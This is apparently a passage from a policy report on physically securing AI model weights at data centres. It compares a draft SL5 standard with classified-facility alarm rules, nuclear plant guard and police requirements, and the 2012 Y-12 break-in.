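A false alarm need not destroy the model if the company keeps copies of the keys elsewhere. Those copies also need protection, including from someone who threatens the people in charge of them. The company would still immediately lose any training since the last checkpoint, and then the time it takes to restart. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a start-up check called attestation, in which a remote service verifies the processors and their software before the machine receives its decryption keys. After erasure, every affected machine would have to go through a check like this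 and reload its weights.

False alarms could be expensive. In an invented example, suppose 100,000 accelerators each cost $2 an hour. A false alarm that idled them for six hours would waste $1.2 million. One a week would waste about $62 million a year and take the site out of service for 3.6 per cent of the time. The Foundation for American Innovation also says that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. After several false alarms, managers might well switch the system off.

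A compromise is to have the module erase its key automatically when someone opens it, but have a guard check building alarms on camera before triggering a wider erasure. That check might take a minute or two, much less than a 12-minute response. The guard would need clear authority to stop a very expensive training run without calling an executive first.

### Who checks the building

The government accredits a SCIF before anyone may keep intelligence in it. Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits the building instead. The company also vets its own staff.

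A developer without government work may have to rely on its own security chief for accreditation, since agencies accredit SCIFs for their own secrets. A security chief also knows the site better than a visiting inspector would. But he works for executives who want the building open, in an industry where a company can lose its lead through a few months' delay. If he withdrew accreditation, he would shut down his employer's main laboratory, while an agency that withdraws it from a contractor can take its secrets elsewhere.

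Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably does not against an attacker with $1 billion. An independent assessor would remove most of the conflict of interest, but might know little about the attacker's latest methods without government help. The draft is more direct about vetting, saying that companies may need government involvement or new legal powers.

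### Guards and police

The SL5 draft mentions security guards once, in a quoted NIST passage which notes that guards may control how many people enter a mantrap. It does not require a guard force or specify how many guards a site needs, how they should train or whether they should be armed. It also does not cover agreements with police or the use of force. RAND's 2024 benchmarks, by contrast, call for several armed guards at SL5.

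The omission is partly excusable because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company can hire guards in months. Later versions will also build on existing government standards, which contain more controls. But some parts of a response take years to prepare. A guard post near the server hall has to be in the building plans, and a legislature has to grant any powers that guards need but don't already have under the law.

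The draft's rules could also slow the response. Police officers and paramedics would lack the company's top clearance, so they would need a cleared escort inside the Red Zone, and the text makes no exception for emergencies. The ban on wireless devices would cover their radios, which the shielding would block in any case. Mantraps could also delay a team of officers. A site can solve these problems with emergency overrides and wired communications, but it has to plan them with the police in advance, and an override is another mechanism that attackers could exploit.

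RAND's summary of its inference design covers restricted physical access but not guards or police. Minimal staffing would leave fewer people inside to bribe or threaten, but it could also leave fewer people nearby to check an alarm, unless guards worked outside the protected area.

The SL5 draft gives only two response times, 5 and 15 minutes, both taken from the rules for classified facilities. It gives no figure for how long the walls and doors must hold until responders arrive.

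## Alarm response times in rules for classified facilities

The 5- and 15-minute response times in the SL5 draft come from the rules for SCIFs. Those rules also specify who monitors the alarms, who goes to the room and who may open it, and the two times are hard to interpret without these details. Most of the details suit a locked room containing papers, where a responder usually has to find out why an alarm went off.

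### Where the numbers come from

The Intelligence Community's rules for SCIFs begin with the directive *ICD 705 SCIFs*. The standard beneath it, ICS 705-1, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires alarms but uses the response times in the federal regulation on Top Secret information. Builders and security officers work from a longer manual, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which covers alarms in chapter 7.

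The regulation is 32 CFR 2001.43. *Safeguarding*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives the text as of August 2026. In the table below, "security in depth" means extra layers of protection around the storage area.

| What is stored, and how | Responders must arrive within | Alternative to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, in an approved safe | 15 minutes | A check every two hours, or security in depth plus an approved lock |
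| Top Secret, in the open, with security in depth | 15 minutes | None |
| Top Secret, in the open, without security in depth | 5 minutes | None |
| Secret, in the open, with security in depth | 30 minutes | A check every four hours |

SCIFs cannot use the alternatives in the last column, because they need an alarm system whenever they are empty.

A separate rule, 32 CFR 117.15 (*Safeguarding classified information* in the eCFR), covers companies that hold classified material for government work and contains most of the detail on guards and police. Both this rule and the SCIF rules draw on UL 2050, an alarm standard from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories. SCIF alarms must meet the standard's "Extent 3" level of protection. A contractor's SCIF also needs a current UL certificate, which the company must renew after any change to the system. Under the contractor rule, a testing laboratory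 issues such certificates through the alarm company and inspects a sample of that company's installations.

### Why open storage gets five minutes

Staff in a closed-storage SCIF keep all classified material in approved safes, while staff in an open-storage SCIF may leave it on desks and shelves or in running computers. The regulation does not explain why the response times differ, but the safes are the likely reason. After the alarm goes off, an intruder can pick up exposed material in seconds but needs longer to open a safe. The SCIF specifications fit this explanation because they set no forced-entry requirement for the walls of a closed-storage area where nobody discusses classified information, which leaves the safe to provide the delay.

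For open storage without security in depth, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests reinforcing the plasterboard walls with steel mesh or plywood. Its chapter on certain SCIFs abroad refers builders to the same two walls for "five minutes of forced-entry protection". The sensors normally have to be inside the SCIF, so an intruder who cuts through the wall may not set off an alarm until he is through it. The wall's delay would then be over before a five-minute response began, and he could have five minutes alone with the papers. Guards therefore have a chance to contain a thief and find out what he took, but little chance to keep him from reaching it.

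Security in depth is meant to detect an intruder before he reaches the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). It requires only one additional layer, which can be a compound with its own response force, a building with separate access controls and alarms, an alarmed office area around the SCIF, a fenced compound with a controlled gate, or another measure approved by the accrediting official. If a SCIF has security in depth, the official can accept lighter walls and extend the alarm response time for open storage from 5 minutes to 15.

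The extension is justified only if the outer layer provides about ten minutes of extra warning. An alarmed building with guards might do that. A fence probably would not, since the specifications do not require an alarm on it and a fit person can climb it in seconds. The official can refuse the extension, so much depends on his judgement. At SCIFs abroad that are outside an ambassador's authority, the normal response time for open storage is five minutes, even though security in depth is compulsory.

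### One alarm, from sensor to reset

The last person to leave a SCIF arms the alarm system, which must have switches on the perimeter doors and motion sensors inside. Every six months, testers check the motion sensors by walking four steps at one step a second, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. A door switch must react before the door has opened by more than the door's thickness. The alarm on the main door may be delayed by up to 30 seconds so that staff can switch the system off, but this could also give an intruder that long inside before anyone hears an alarm.

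The alarm signal travels to a monitoring station over an encrypted line. Tampering and sensor failures also trigger alarms. The eCFR contractor rule calls for "line security", meaning electronic monitoring of the connection for signs of interference. A contractor without it needs two independent ways to transmit the alarm. These measures protect against an attacker deliberately cutting a cable. If the system stops working, cleared staff must occupy the SCIF until the system is repaired, or guards must watch the outside continuously.

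The government, the contractor or a commercial alarm company may run the monitoring station. Under the contractor rule, the operators need Secret clearances, and a US citizen eligible for a Secret clearance must supervise them at all times. In a SCIF, every alarm counts as an unauthorised entry until someone has resolved it.

The response time runs from "alarm annunciation", when the system announces the alarm, so it includes the time the operator takes to call the responders. This is stricter than an earlier rule, in the Federal Register (1995), which counted 15 minutes "from time of notification". A guard company could read that as the moment when somebody told its guards. The response time ends when the responders arrive, but the regulation sets no minimum number of responders and does not require weapons, so a single unarmed guard who arrives in time meets the limit. The interruption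 calculation instead counts the time until enough people have arrived to stop the intruder.

Contractors also get some leeway, since responders need to meet the limit only 80 per cent of the time. At the hypothetical data centre from the first section, a 5-minute response gave a 0.94 probability of interruption. If one response in five came too late to stop the attacker, that probability would fall to about 0.75. An attacker could make a late response much more likely than one in five by striking during, for example, a snowstorm or a football match.

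At a SCIF, the responders secure the area as far as a written agreement allows. Someone cleared for the intelligence inside must arrive within 60 minutes of the alarm signal, unless the accrediting official has approved a different time. That person inspects the room, tries to find the cause and resets the alarm before the responders leave. The alarm system must not reset automatically.

The procedure for contractors' other classified areas is looser than the SCIF procedure. If the alarm resets within a reasonable time and the responders see no damage, nobody has to go in, and the responders do not need clearances. An intruder who picked the lock, closed the door and stood still might pass that check, while the SCIF procedure gives staff a much better chance of catching him. This matters because an intruder could plant a device, which is most useful to an attacker when nobody knows about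 the break-in.

Monitoring staff at a SCIF record the time, source and type of each alarm and what they did about it, and keep the records for two years. Contractors keep theirs for 12 months and include when responders set out and arrived, so an inspector can check the 80 per cent figure. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes the sensor tests almost step by step but lets the accrediting official decide how to test the guards. An official could therefore know that every motion sensor works without ever seeing the guards respond to an intruder.

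A SCIF may have at most one false alarm every 30 days in each separately controlled part of its alarm system. If there are more, technicians must find and fix the cause. This limit would be a useful target for a site that erases its keys when an alarm goes off. At the hypothetical cost of $1.2 million per false alarm, one every 30 days would cost about $15 million a year, compared with $62 million for one a week. But a large site might have many such parts, each with its own allowance.

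### Guards, police and employees as responders

A contractor may use its own guards, guards from the alarm company, a subcontracted guard service or the local police. Subcontracted guards must work under a classified contract with the contractor or the alarm company. If the police are the main responders, the contractor must get written assurance from the department that officers can arrive within the required time, and the government agency overseeing the contractor must authorise the arrangement.

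The alarm company's guards need clearances only if they have keys or may enter the building or check the safes. Uncleared guards from a commercial station must stay until a cleared representative of the facility arrives or an hour has passed. If nobody has come by then, the station must report the incident to the agency by the end of the next business day. Under the SCIF rules, responders may not leave before the inspection.

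If an alarm does not reset and the first responders see damage, a cleared team must take over from any uncleared responders. This handover makes sense when the intruder has gone and the main concern is who sees the papers. If the intruder is still inside, waiting for the cleared team gives the intruder more time. The contractor rule calls for responders to help catch intruders "if possible", but it does not specify whether uncleared police may follow an intruder into the room.

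SCIF staff must admit emergency personnel and escort them as far as is practical. Anyone who sees classified information signs a statement about it afterwards when feasible. Police officers may bring their weapons in. The SL5 draft has no such exception for emergencies and could adopt this one almost word for word.

A SCIF that relies on outside responders must also keep a written agreement with them. The agreement covers how quickly the responders and the cleared person will arrive, what the responders do on arrival, whom they should contact and how long they must stay. The specifications do not require it to cover the number of responders, their weapons or who will be in command.

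When traffic or distance makes the normal response time for Top Secret material impossible, the overseeing agency may allow a contractor up to 30 minutes, even where the normal limit is 5 minutes. The agency must record the decision, and the alarm certificate must show the longer time. The waiver process for SCIFs is stricter. The accrediting official must justify the exception to the head or deputy head of their intelligence agency, describe the remaining risk, and estimate when the site will meet the standard.

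The eCFR rule also covers places with no suitable guards. The agency may let the police respond to alarms from a commercial monitoring station, or let the contractor wire the alarm directly to a police station or emergency dispatch centre. The people who monitor the alarm there do not need clearances, but a contractor's representative must go to the site immediately. If no guards are available and the police refuse to respond, the agency may approve cleared employees as the only responders.

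### Applying the rules to a hall of accelerators

A data hall of running accelerators is most like open storage. According to STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), a copy of a US Defense Department checklist, classified computer equipment that no authorised person is watching must be under guard or in a safe, vault, secure room, open storage area or SCIF. A company cannot lock thousands of accelerators in a safe during a training run, and their memory contains readable weights throughout. Backup drives, however, could go into a safe and qualify as closed storage.

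Thiergart and colleagues set alarm response times of 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage, but don't specify which applies to a data hall. They also leave out the longer response time that the original SCIF rules allow for open storage with security in depth, although their draft requires security in depth at every site. A developer who followed the original rules could therefore argue for 15 minutes, while one who read only the draft would probably choose 5.

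At the invented data centre, a 15-minute response instead of a 5-minute one would cut the probability of interruption from 0.94 to zero. If the only alarm were on the hall door, 3 minutes from the weights, even a 5-minute response would be too slow. The outer layers make 5 minutes fast enough, but a developer that used them to justify 15 minutes would lose that benefit. A later version of the draft should rule this out or set the response time from a calculation for each site.

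SCIFs need alarms when they are unoccupied, and staff switch off most of the motion detection while they work. Emergency exits and tamper circuits stay armed, but spotting an intruder then depends mainly on the people inside. This is a problem for a data hall that technicians never leave. For continuously staffed SCIFs in the highest-threat locations abroad, the specifications require a duress alarm, which staff can use to call for help, and a 5-minute response. Those rules fit a busy data centre better than the rules for an office that is empty at night.

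The procedures responders follow on arrival would help most against someone who enters covertly. A cleared person has to go in after every alarm, and the alarm stays on until someone has looked for the cause. An AI developer would need specialists on call within an hour of every site, and under the draft's two-person rule it would have to send two. They would have far more to check than a room of safes, and finding a small device among thousands of racks could take days. The developer would therefore need to decide in advance which machines to shut down during the search.

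The same procedures offer very little protection against an armed team. The rules do not require responders who can win a fight, and they sometimes allow unarmed employees to respond. Under a 5-minute limit, one guard could arrive to face the kind of team that RAND includes in its highest attacker class. The classified rules may work well enough for their purpose, since a burglar usually leaves when someone comes, and an agency that knows which papers he saw can try to limit the damage. But they do not cover raids, so an AI developer's compliance with them is not evidence of protection against one.

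The government accreditor is also hard to replace. The *Open Storage Approval Checklist* (2022) describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) approves defence contractors' open storage areas. For SCIFs, the Intelligence Community's *ICS 705 2* requires other intelligence agencies to accept any accreditation without waivers, so they have a stake in whether it was sound. Government officials also decide whether a fence counts as security in depth, whether a 15-minute response is acceptable and how to test the guards. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security officer would make all these decisions.

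A developer could hire a testing laboratory to inspect its alarms, much as UL does for contractors, and could publish its response records or give them to an outside auditor. But only government teams, or contractors working for them, may search a SCIF for hidden surveillance devices, and a company without a government sponsor is not entitled to their services.

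## Nuclear power plants: armed responders and police agreements

The rules for classified facilities require someone to respond to an alarm, but nuclear power plants in the United States must have guards able to defeat attackers. Private companies own most of these plants, so the plants' rules are the closest precedent for an AI developer that expects an armed raid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, makes each owner responsible for defeating attackers with its own guards. Owners must also seek agreements with the police, but the NRC has not let them count on police help. In June 2026 it proposed loosening both requirements, and the public could comment until 27 July.

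### The attacker a plant must defeat

The NRC describes the attacker in a design basis threat, which it has included in its rules since 1979 and reviews regularly, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The current public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, covers open assault, stealth and deception, including diversions. The attackers may enter as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or individually. They have military skills, know which equipment to target and are "willing to kill or be killed". They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. An insider may pass them information, disable alarms for them or take part in the shooting. The owner must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyberattack.

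The public text leaves out the number of attackers, which is what someone planning a guard force most needs to know. Publishing it would also help real attackers decide how many people to bring. The SL5 draft gives a budget and a number of experts, but these don't indicate how many people might attack a site in person.

RAND's scores also allow for reluctance among attackers, whereas the NRC assumes attackers who are ready to die. But the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) refers to the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". An AI company that used the nuclear description to support a claim of SL5, which concerns attacks by states, would therefore have planned for the wrong attacker.

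The description also limits an owner's duty, because the NRC regards it as the set of attackers that a private force should reasonably have to defend against. Owners need not plan for anything stronger, although the NRC expects guards to fight any attackers who come. It considers the defence of critical infrastructure a responsibility shared with the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security and the police. Nobody has set a similar limit for AI developers, so a company cannot tell where its duty ends and the government's begins.

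Regulators can quickly impose a description of the threat that sites must defend against if they already have the power to do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to its description in April 2003 and turned them into a general rule, *Design Basis Threat*, four years later.

### Armed responders and the protective strategy

The owner's written plan for defeating this attacker is called its protective strategy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the owner must at all times be able to detect intruders, assess the alarm, and intercept and neutralise the intruders so that they cannot seriously damage the reactor core or sabotage spent fuel. Denial is therefore a legal duty, though the rule sets no minimum probability of success.

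Planning starts from target sets, the combinations of equipment that attackers would have to disable together to cause the damage. Reactors have backup pumps and power supplies, so wrecking one machine is rarely enough, and the guards succeed if they protect at least one item in every set. Backup copies of model weights make the guards' job harder, because a thief needs only one copy and the guards have to protect them all.

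Vital equipment must be behind at least two physical barriers. Perimeter sensors must detect intruders before they get through the outer barrier, so the inner barriers delay them after the alarm, which the wall of a typical SCIF does not do.

The alarms sound in two stations, both staffed around the clock, and attackers must not be able to disable both with a single act. An operator in one station cannot change a sensor's status unless the operator in the other agrees. These rules address two weaknesses of the interruption calculation: a shared failure that disables several sensors at once, and an insider who switches one off.

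The armed responders must stay inside the protected area at all times, and the owner may not give them other duties that could interfere with the response. The owner determines and records how many responders its strategy needs, which must be at least ten. Armed security officers elsewhere on the site can reinforce the responders. After an alarm, the owner determines whether the threat is real, sends the responders and notifies the police.

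The reactor rule requires responders to act within "predetermined time lines" that the owner sets in its strategy, not within a stated number of minutes. Each site therefore has to derive its own times from its barriers and sensors. This would suit a data centre better than the SL5 draft's 5 and 15 minutes. An owner could still get the times wrong, but an inspector could check them against the site.

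Whether ten responders are enough depends on the number of attackers, which is not published. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now proposes to drop the minimum and let each owner determine its own figure. A small reactor with strong built-in protection might well need fewer than ten. But a fixed minimum is easy to inspect, and an owner that sets its own figure has a financial reason to set it low, because it pays the guards. The NRC would still review new applicants' plans and inspect existing owners' changes, so the quality of the analysis would depend heavily on its inspectors.

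Under the same proposal, some owners could avoid most of the reactor rule by showing that the design basis attackers could not cause a harmful release of radiation, even without guards, operators or alarms to stop them. Some cybersecurity and staff screening rules would still apply. An AI developer might aim for similar protection against theft by using hardware that leaves nothing readable when someone breaks into it. Erasing keys when a building alarm goes off would not pass the NRC's test, because it depends on the alarm.

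### Why plants have had to win without the police

Nuclear power plants need their own armed responders partly because outside help may be so far away that saboteurs finish long before it arrives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025) also gives a legal reason. Owners cannot compel a police agency to keep the capabilities it has listed in an agreement, and the NRC has no authority over the police. The NRC therefore required owners, in rules from 2007 and 2009, to be able to defeat the design basis attackers without outside help.

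The 2025 document proposed to relax this by reinterpreting the existing rules. Even after attackers have wrecked equipment, operators may have time to save the core if they can work safely. An owner could set a "Security Bounding Time", starting when the attack begins. Before that time runs out, guards and police would have to end the attackers' interference, and operators would have to finish the work that prevents core damage. For example, if damage would begin three hours after the attack starts and the operators need one hour of undisturbed work, the guards and police have two hours to clear the places where the operators must work. Police who are 30 minutes away would arrive too late to stop the first explosion but could still help prevent core damage.

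The owner would have to justify its figure and develop a tactical plan with the police. Officers would not have to meet the training requirements for plant guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is confident that agencies will honour their commitments and do their best, an assumption it already makes in emergency planning. The agencies are probably willing, but their officers can still be too few or too far away.

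There is also some reason to doubt that plants and police have done much joint planning. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioner referred to the "current, diminished state of activity" of the Integrated Response Program, under which they plan their response together, when voting on an early version of the proposal. Activity may have increased since then, but a regulator that wants to rely on the police should be able to show that it has.

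The June 2026 proposal goes further than the reinterpretation. It would let owners rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the site, or solely on them with the Commission's prior approval. The NRC expects reactors with security built into their design to be the most likely to use the new alternatives.

A data centre has no similar grace period against theft, because engineers cannot undo the copying of model weights. A system that erases the encryption keys could create one, if it works. A developer without such a system should assume, as the NRC did for years, that the guards on site have to stop the attack.

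### What goes into a police agreement

Paragraph (k)(9) of the reactor rule requires owners, "to the extent practicable", to document and maintain current agreements with the relevant police agencies, including "estimated response times and capabilities". Owners must therefore keep the agreements up to date, though the paragraph sets no interval for renewal. The response times are only estimates, so the police do not guarantee them. Including capabilities is an improvement on the SCIF rules, whose written agreements need not cover how many responders come or what weapons they have.

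The Code of Federal Regulations rule also covers practical problems that the SL5 draft leaves open. Both of a plant's alarm stations must have an ordinary telephone link and a two-way radio link to the police. The radio link may go through an intermediary. Police on official duty are exempt from the weapons search at the entrance, and the owner needs procedures that give authorised emergency personnel prompt access.

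A different rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *LLEA coordination* (LLEA stands for "local law enforcement agency"), covers the more dangerous radioactive sources, such as some of those used in hospitals and industry. The user must describe its premises, materials and security measures to the local police, and tell them that it will request a "timely armed response" to any theft or sabotage. If the police decline to take part or do not reply within 60 days, the user must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within three business days. The user must keep records of its efforts to coordinate for three years. It must coordinate with the police again at least every 12 months, and also after any change to the site that leaves the material more vulnerable.

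A nuclear power plant must try to get police response times in writing, but the liaison paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the owner to report a refusal. A hospital has a deadline and must report a refusal, but it only has to coordinate with the police and does not need a signed agreement. This is strange, since a hospital with no armed guards depends on the police far more than a plant with at least ten armed responders. An AI company could combine the written response times with the 60-day deadline and yearly renewal.

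Two further rules fill some of the gaps. The 2026 proposal would require holders of mid-grade nuclear material to give the police information about the site and to make periodic training available to them. For spent fuel stores, people independent of the security programme must verify the link with the police or other response force every 24 months, under a rule reproduced by FindLaw. None of these provisions amounts to a model agreement, but together they cover most of what one would need:

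| Subject | What the nuclear rules provide | What an AI site would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | The plant notifies police of a threat | Who answers at night, at the agency and at the site |
| Response | Estimated times and capabilities | How many officers come first, with what weapons, and how bad weather affects the time |
| Command | Someone on site at all times who can direct the guards | Who takes over when police arrive |
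| Radio | Two-way radio and telephone to both alarm stations | Wired links where shielding blocks radio |
| Site familiarisation | Information and training for police (proposed, for mid-grade material) | Which plans officers may keep, and who escorts them |
| Joint exercises | Exercises for the guards | How often police take part, and who pays |
| Renewal | Coordination every 12 months for radioactive sources | A fixed date, and an earlier review after new construction or a change of police chief |

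The agreement must be clearest about command, where vagueness is most dangerous, because officers who enter during a gunfight will meet armed people they don't know, and some of the attackers may be dressed as guards. It should settle how guards identify themselves, whether they hold their positions or withdraw, and who can order either. Joint exercises are the best way to test these arrangements. The company also needs to check that the agency's officers have legal powers at the site, because the nearest police may not.

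A police agency may refuse to sign an agreement because it is short of officers or fears being sued if it arrives late. Under the current rules, a power plant should record its attempts to get an agreement, but its defence strategy does not depend on the police. A plant that relied on them under the 2026 proposal would be underdefended if the agency refused to sign, or signed and then lost its tactical team to budget cuts. An AI developer that lost police support it relied on would have to hire more responders of its own, slow intruders down more, or keep the weights somewhere else. The developer should settle whether it can rely on the police before it buys the land, when it can still choose another county.

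### When guards may shoot, and with what

Under the reactor rule, owners train a plant's armed guards to prevent or impede sabotage with enough force to counter the force used against them. Guards may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it necessary to defend themselves or others, or in other circumstances that state or federal law allows. The rule adds no circumstances of its own, so whether a shooting is lawful can depend on the state.

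Guards at a reactor can often justify deadly force as defence of others, because a man carrying explosives towards the cooling pumps endangers everyone on the site and perhaps many people beyond it. The argument is much weaker for a thief running towards the fence with a model on a drive, however much the model is worth. Unless the thief threatens someone, a guard who shot him could face a murder charge in many states. This weakens containment as a plan for AI sites, because guards may have no lawful way to stop a fleeing thief except by catching him. Locked exits and vehicle barriers would help keep him on the site without raising the question of deadly force.

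A separate body of law covers which weapons guards may have. Attackers with automatic rifles would outgun guards in a state that bans such weapons. Congress addressed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act (Federal Register, 2009). Under that section, the NRC can designate classes of licensees whose guards may use firearms, ammunition and other devices despite state, local and certain federal firearms laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) put the section into effect 18 years after the Act. Guards with access to these weapons must also pass a firearms background check.

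Section 161A overrides laws about weapons but does not widen the circumstances in which a guard may fire one. If Congress passed an identical provision for AI companies, they could equip their guards to match a well-armed team of attackers, but the guards would have no more right than before to shoot a fleeing thief.

### Testing guards against mock attackers

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers assault the plant and the guards try to stop them, which can show whether responders would win once they arrive. Owners currently hold four smaller tactical response drills a year, and every member of each shift takes part in one force-on-force exercise a year. The NRC runs its own exercises at each plant at least once every three years, under section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act.

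Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal, owners would hold only two tactical drills a year, and each guard would take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years. Each owner would still stage at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that the training programmes are mature, that guards have consistently kept up the skills they need, and that full exercises take more resources than any other part of the programme. It adds that exercises are only one way to evaluate guards. But they are the closest guards come to a real attack, and a guard who left after two years might never take part in one.

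A few exercises also provide little evidence of how often a guard force would defeat an attack. A force that would lose one attack in five would still win three exercises in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Exercises are more useful for finding particular faults, such as a doorway that blocks a guard's line of fire or a corridor where radios fail.

The exercises are also not fully realistic, since nobody fires live rounds or expects to die. Complete surprise is hard to arrange because the plant has to keep operating safely throughout, with other guards ready for a real attack. Guards who know an exercise is due will be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift, so a good result may overstate how well they would do in a real attack.

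The regulator does not claim that the tests prove a plant secure. In its 2016 decision on options for force-on-force inspections, the Commission determined that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. It also treated the "high assurance" required by security rules as equivalent to the "reasonable assurance" used in safety rules, and the 2026 proposal would write "reasonable assurance" into the security rules. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a guarantee, but it does not address the complaint that an exercise may be too easy. Addressing that would require harder exercises or less advance notice.

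An AI company could easily hire a team to stage a mock attack, but it would have trouble letting outsiders storm a hall that holds live model weights. It could run the exercise in a new hall before the weights arrive, or in a replica of the corridors and doors. Outside observers would make the result more credible, since a company that designs, runs and marks its own test has an incentive to pass itself.

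### What an AI company could copy

A company can adopt much of the nuclear model without any new law. It can write its own design basis threat, build two alarm stations, plan its response around target sets, ask the police for an agreement and, where state law permits, employ armed guards. The cost would probably not deter a large developer. Staffing 13 posts around the clock, for ten armed responders, two alarm operators and a supervisor, takes 2,184 hours a week, or about 55 people working 40 hours each. Cover for holidays, sickness and training would require more people. At an assumed $120,000 each, 55 people would cost $6.6 million a year. The 100,000 accelerators in the earlier false-alarm example, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $1.75 billion a year, so the guards would add less than 0.5% to that.

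Other parts of the nuclear security model depend on federal law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists the statutes behind the nuclear security rules, mainly sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would have to pass similar statutes before a regulator could inspect an AI company's guards and punish the company for failing to defend against the threat described in the rules. Exempting the guards from state firearms laws would also require a statute, since section 161A covers only the NRC's licensees. A state legislature could change its own laws on firearms and deadly force, but only for sites in that state.

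Sharing security plans with police can also make them harder to keep secret. Federal law protects nuclear security plans from disclosure, and owners must keep them from unauthorised people. If an AI company gives a sheriff its floor plan and response times, state public records law may determine who else can see them. Some states exempt security plans from disclosure. Elsewhere, the company might have to show officers the plans during visits without leaving copies, which would make the police slower to find their way in an attack.

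## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear complex

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had many of the protections that the rules for nuclear power plants require, including on-site armed guards, several fences and perimeter sensors. Contractors there make nuclear weapon parts and store highly enriched uranium for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy (DOE). The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences and reached the outside wall of the building that holds the uranium.

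The main official account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which came out a month after the break-in. Private companies ran the site and employed its guards, as they would at most AI data centres.

### From the first fence to the arrest

The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans aged 57 and 63. They cut through four layers of fences, according to the Sixth Circuit's judgment in their criminal appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). The DOE Office of Inspector General counted three, perhaps leaving out a fence farther from the building. Congressman Tim Murphy put the intrusion at around 4:20 a.m. in his opening statement to the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The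 Inspector General's account gives the order of events but no clock times, so nobody can calculate the guards' response time from it.

The sensors worked, and guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. An officer posted inside the uranium building, beside the point of entry, checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. It showed two of the activists, who had already come through one fence and were cutting the next, but the officer did not notice them. Site policy allowed only fixed cameras for this, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him.

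At the building, the activists painted slogans, splashed blood, hung banners and hit the wall with hammers. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often came at night without notice. Managers told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the site had a process for approving such work that included the guard company. Investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

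A supervisor eventually used a mobile phone to send an officer, although site security plans generally prohibited this. The other guards would have heard a radio call, and the site would have recorded it. The officer arrived and stayed in his vehicle to take another call. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to him and surrendered. They offered him bread and read out a statement. He got out but did not draw his weapon or guard it from being grabbed, and he let them wander about and take things from their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and told him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, but the officer looked elsewhere.

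The supervisor secured the scene. A lieutenant then locked down the whole protected area, and tactical teams and armoured vehicles searched for other intruders. Special agents from the Inspector General's office arrested the three.

In a statement printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Congresswoman Loretta Sanchez wrote that she was relieved no "trigger-happy guard" had killed the nun. The officer's restraint may have saved lives, but he could not know what the activists were carrying in their backpacks. He could have kept them away from the backpacks without shooting anyone.

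### Why nobody believed the alarms

Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms a day, according to Sanchez's statement to the House Armed Services Committee. The SCIF limit is one false alarm every 30 days for each part of the system. Assuming 200 a day, the low end of "hundreds", guards would hear 73,000 a year. If real intruders came once in ten years, a guard who dismissed every alarm would be wrong about once in 730,000 alarms. Even guards trained to treat each alarm as real learn on every shift to expect a false one.

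A review in May 2012 found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this, but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system. The sensors set off alarms during the break-in on 28 July, but nobody judged the alarms genuine. The IAEA's definition of detection requires that judgement, so by that definition the site did not detect the activists until they were at the building.

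The probability of interruption can fall sharply when guards dismiss real alarms. Suppose guards at the invented data centre believe only one real alarm in ten. With a 5-minute response, the probability falls from 0.94 to about 0.14, or to 0.09 if a guard who dismisses the first alarm always dismisses the second. Faster guards or thicker walls would do little to raise it.

### Broken cameras and temporary fixes

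A working camera lets a guard tell within seconds whether an alarm is false or there is a real intruder. One fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its own as critical, and the Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first gave investigators a repair time of 5 to 10 days, then admitted that repair times were a goal and not a requirement.

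The tests were also weak, because staff checked that a device was sending a signal but not that all its features worked. One feature had failed that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken. Guards also started their shifts without a list of broken equipment, so they often found out that a camera wasn't working when they tried to use it.

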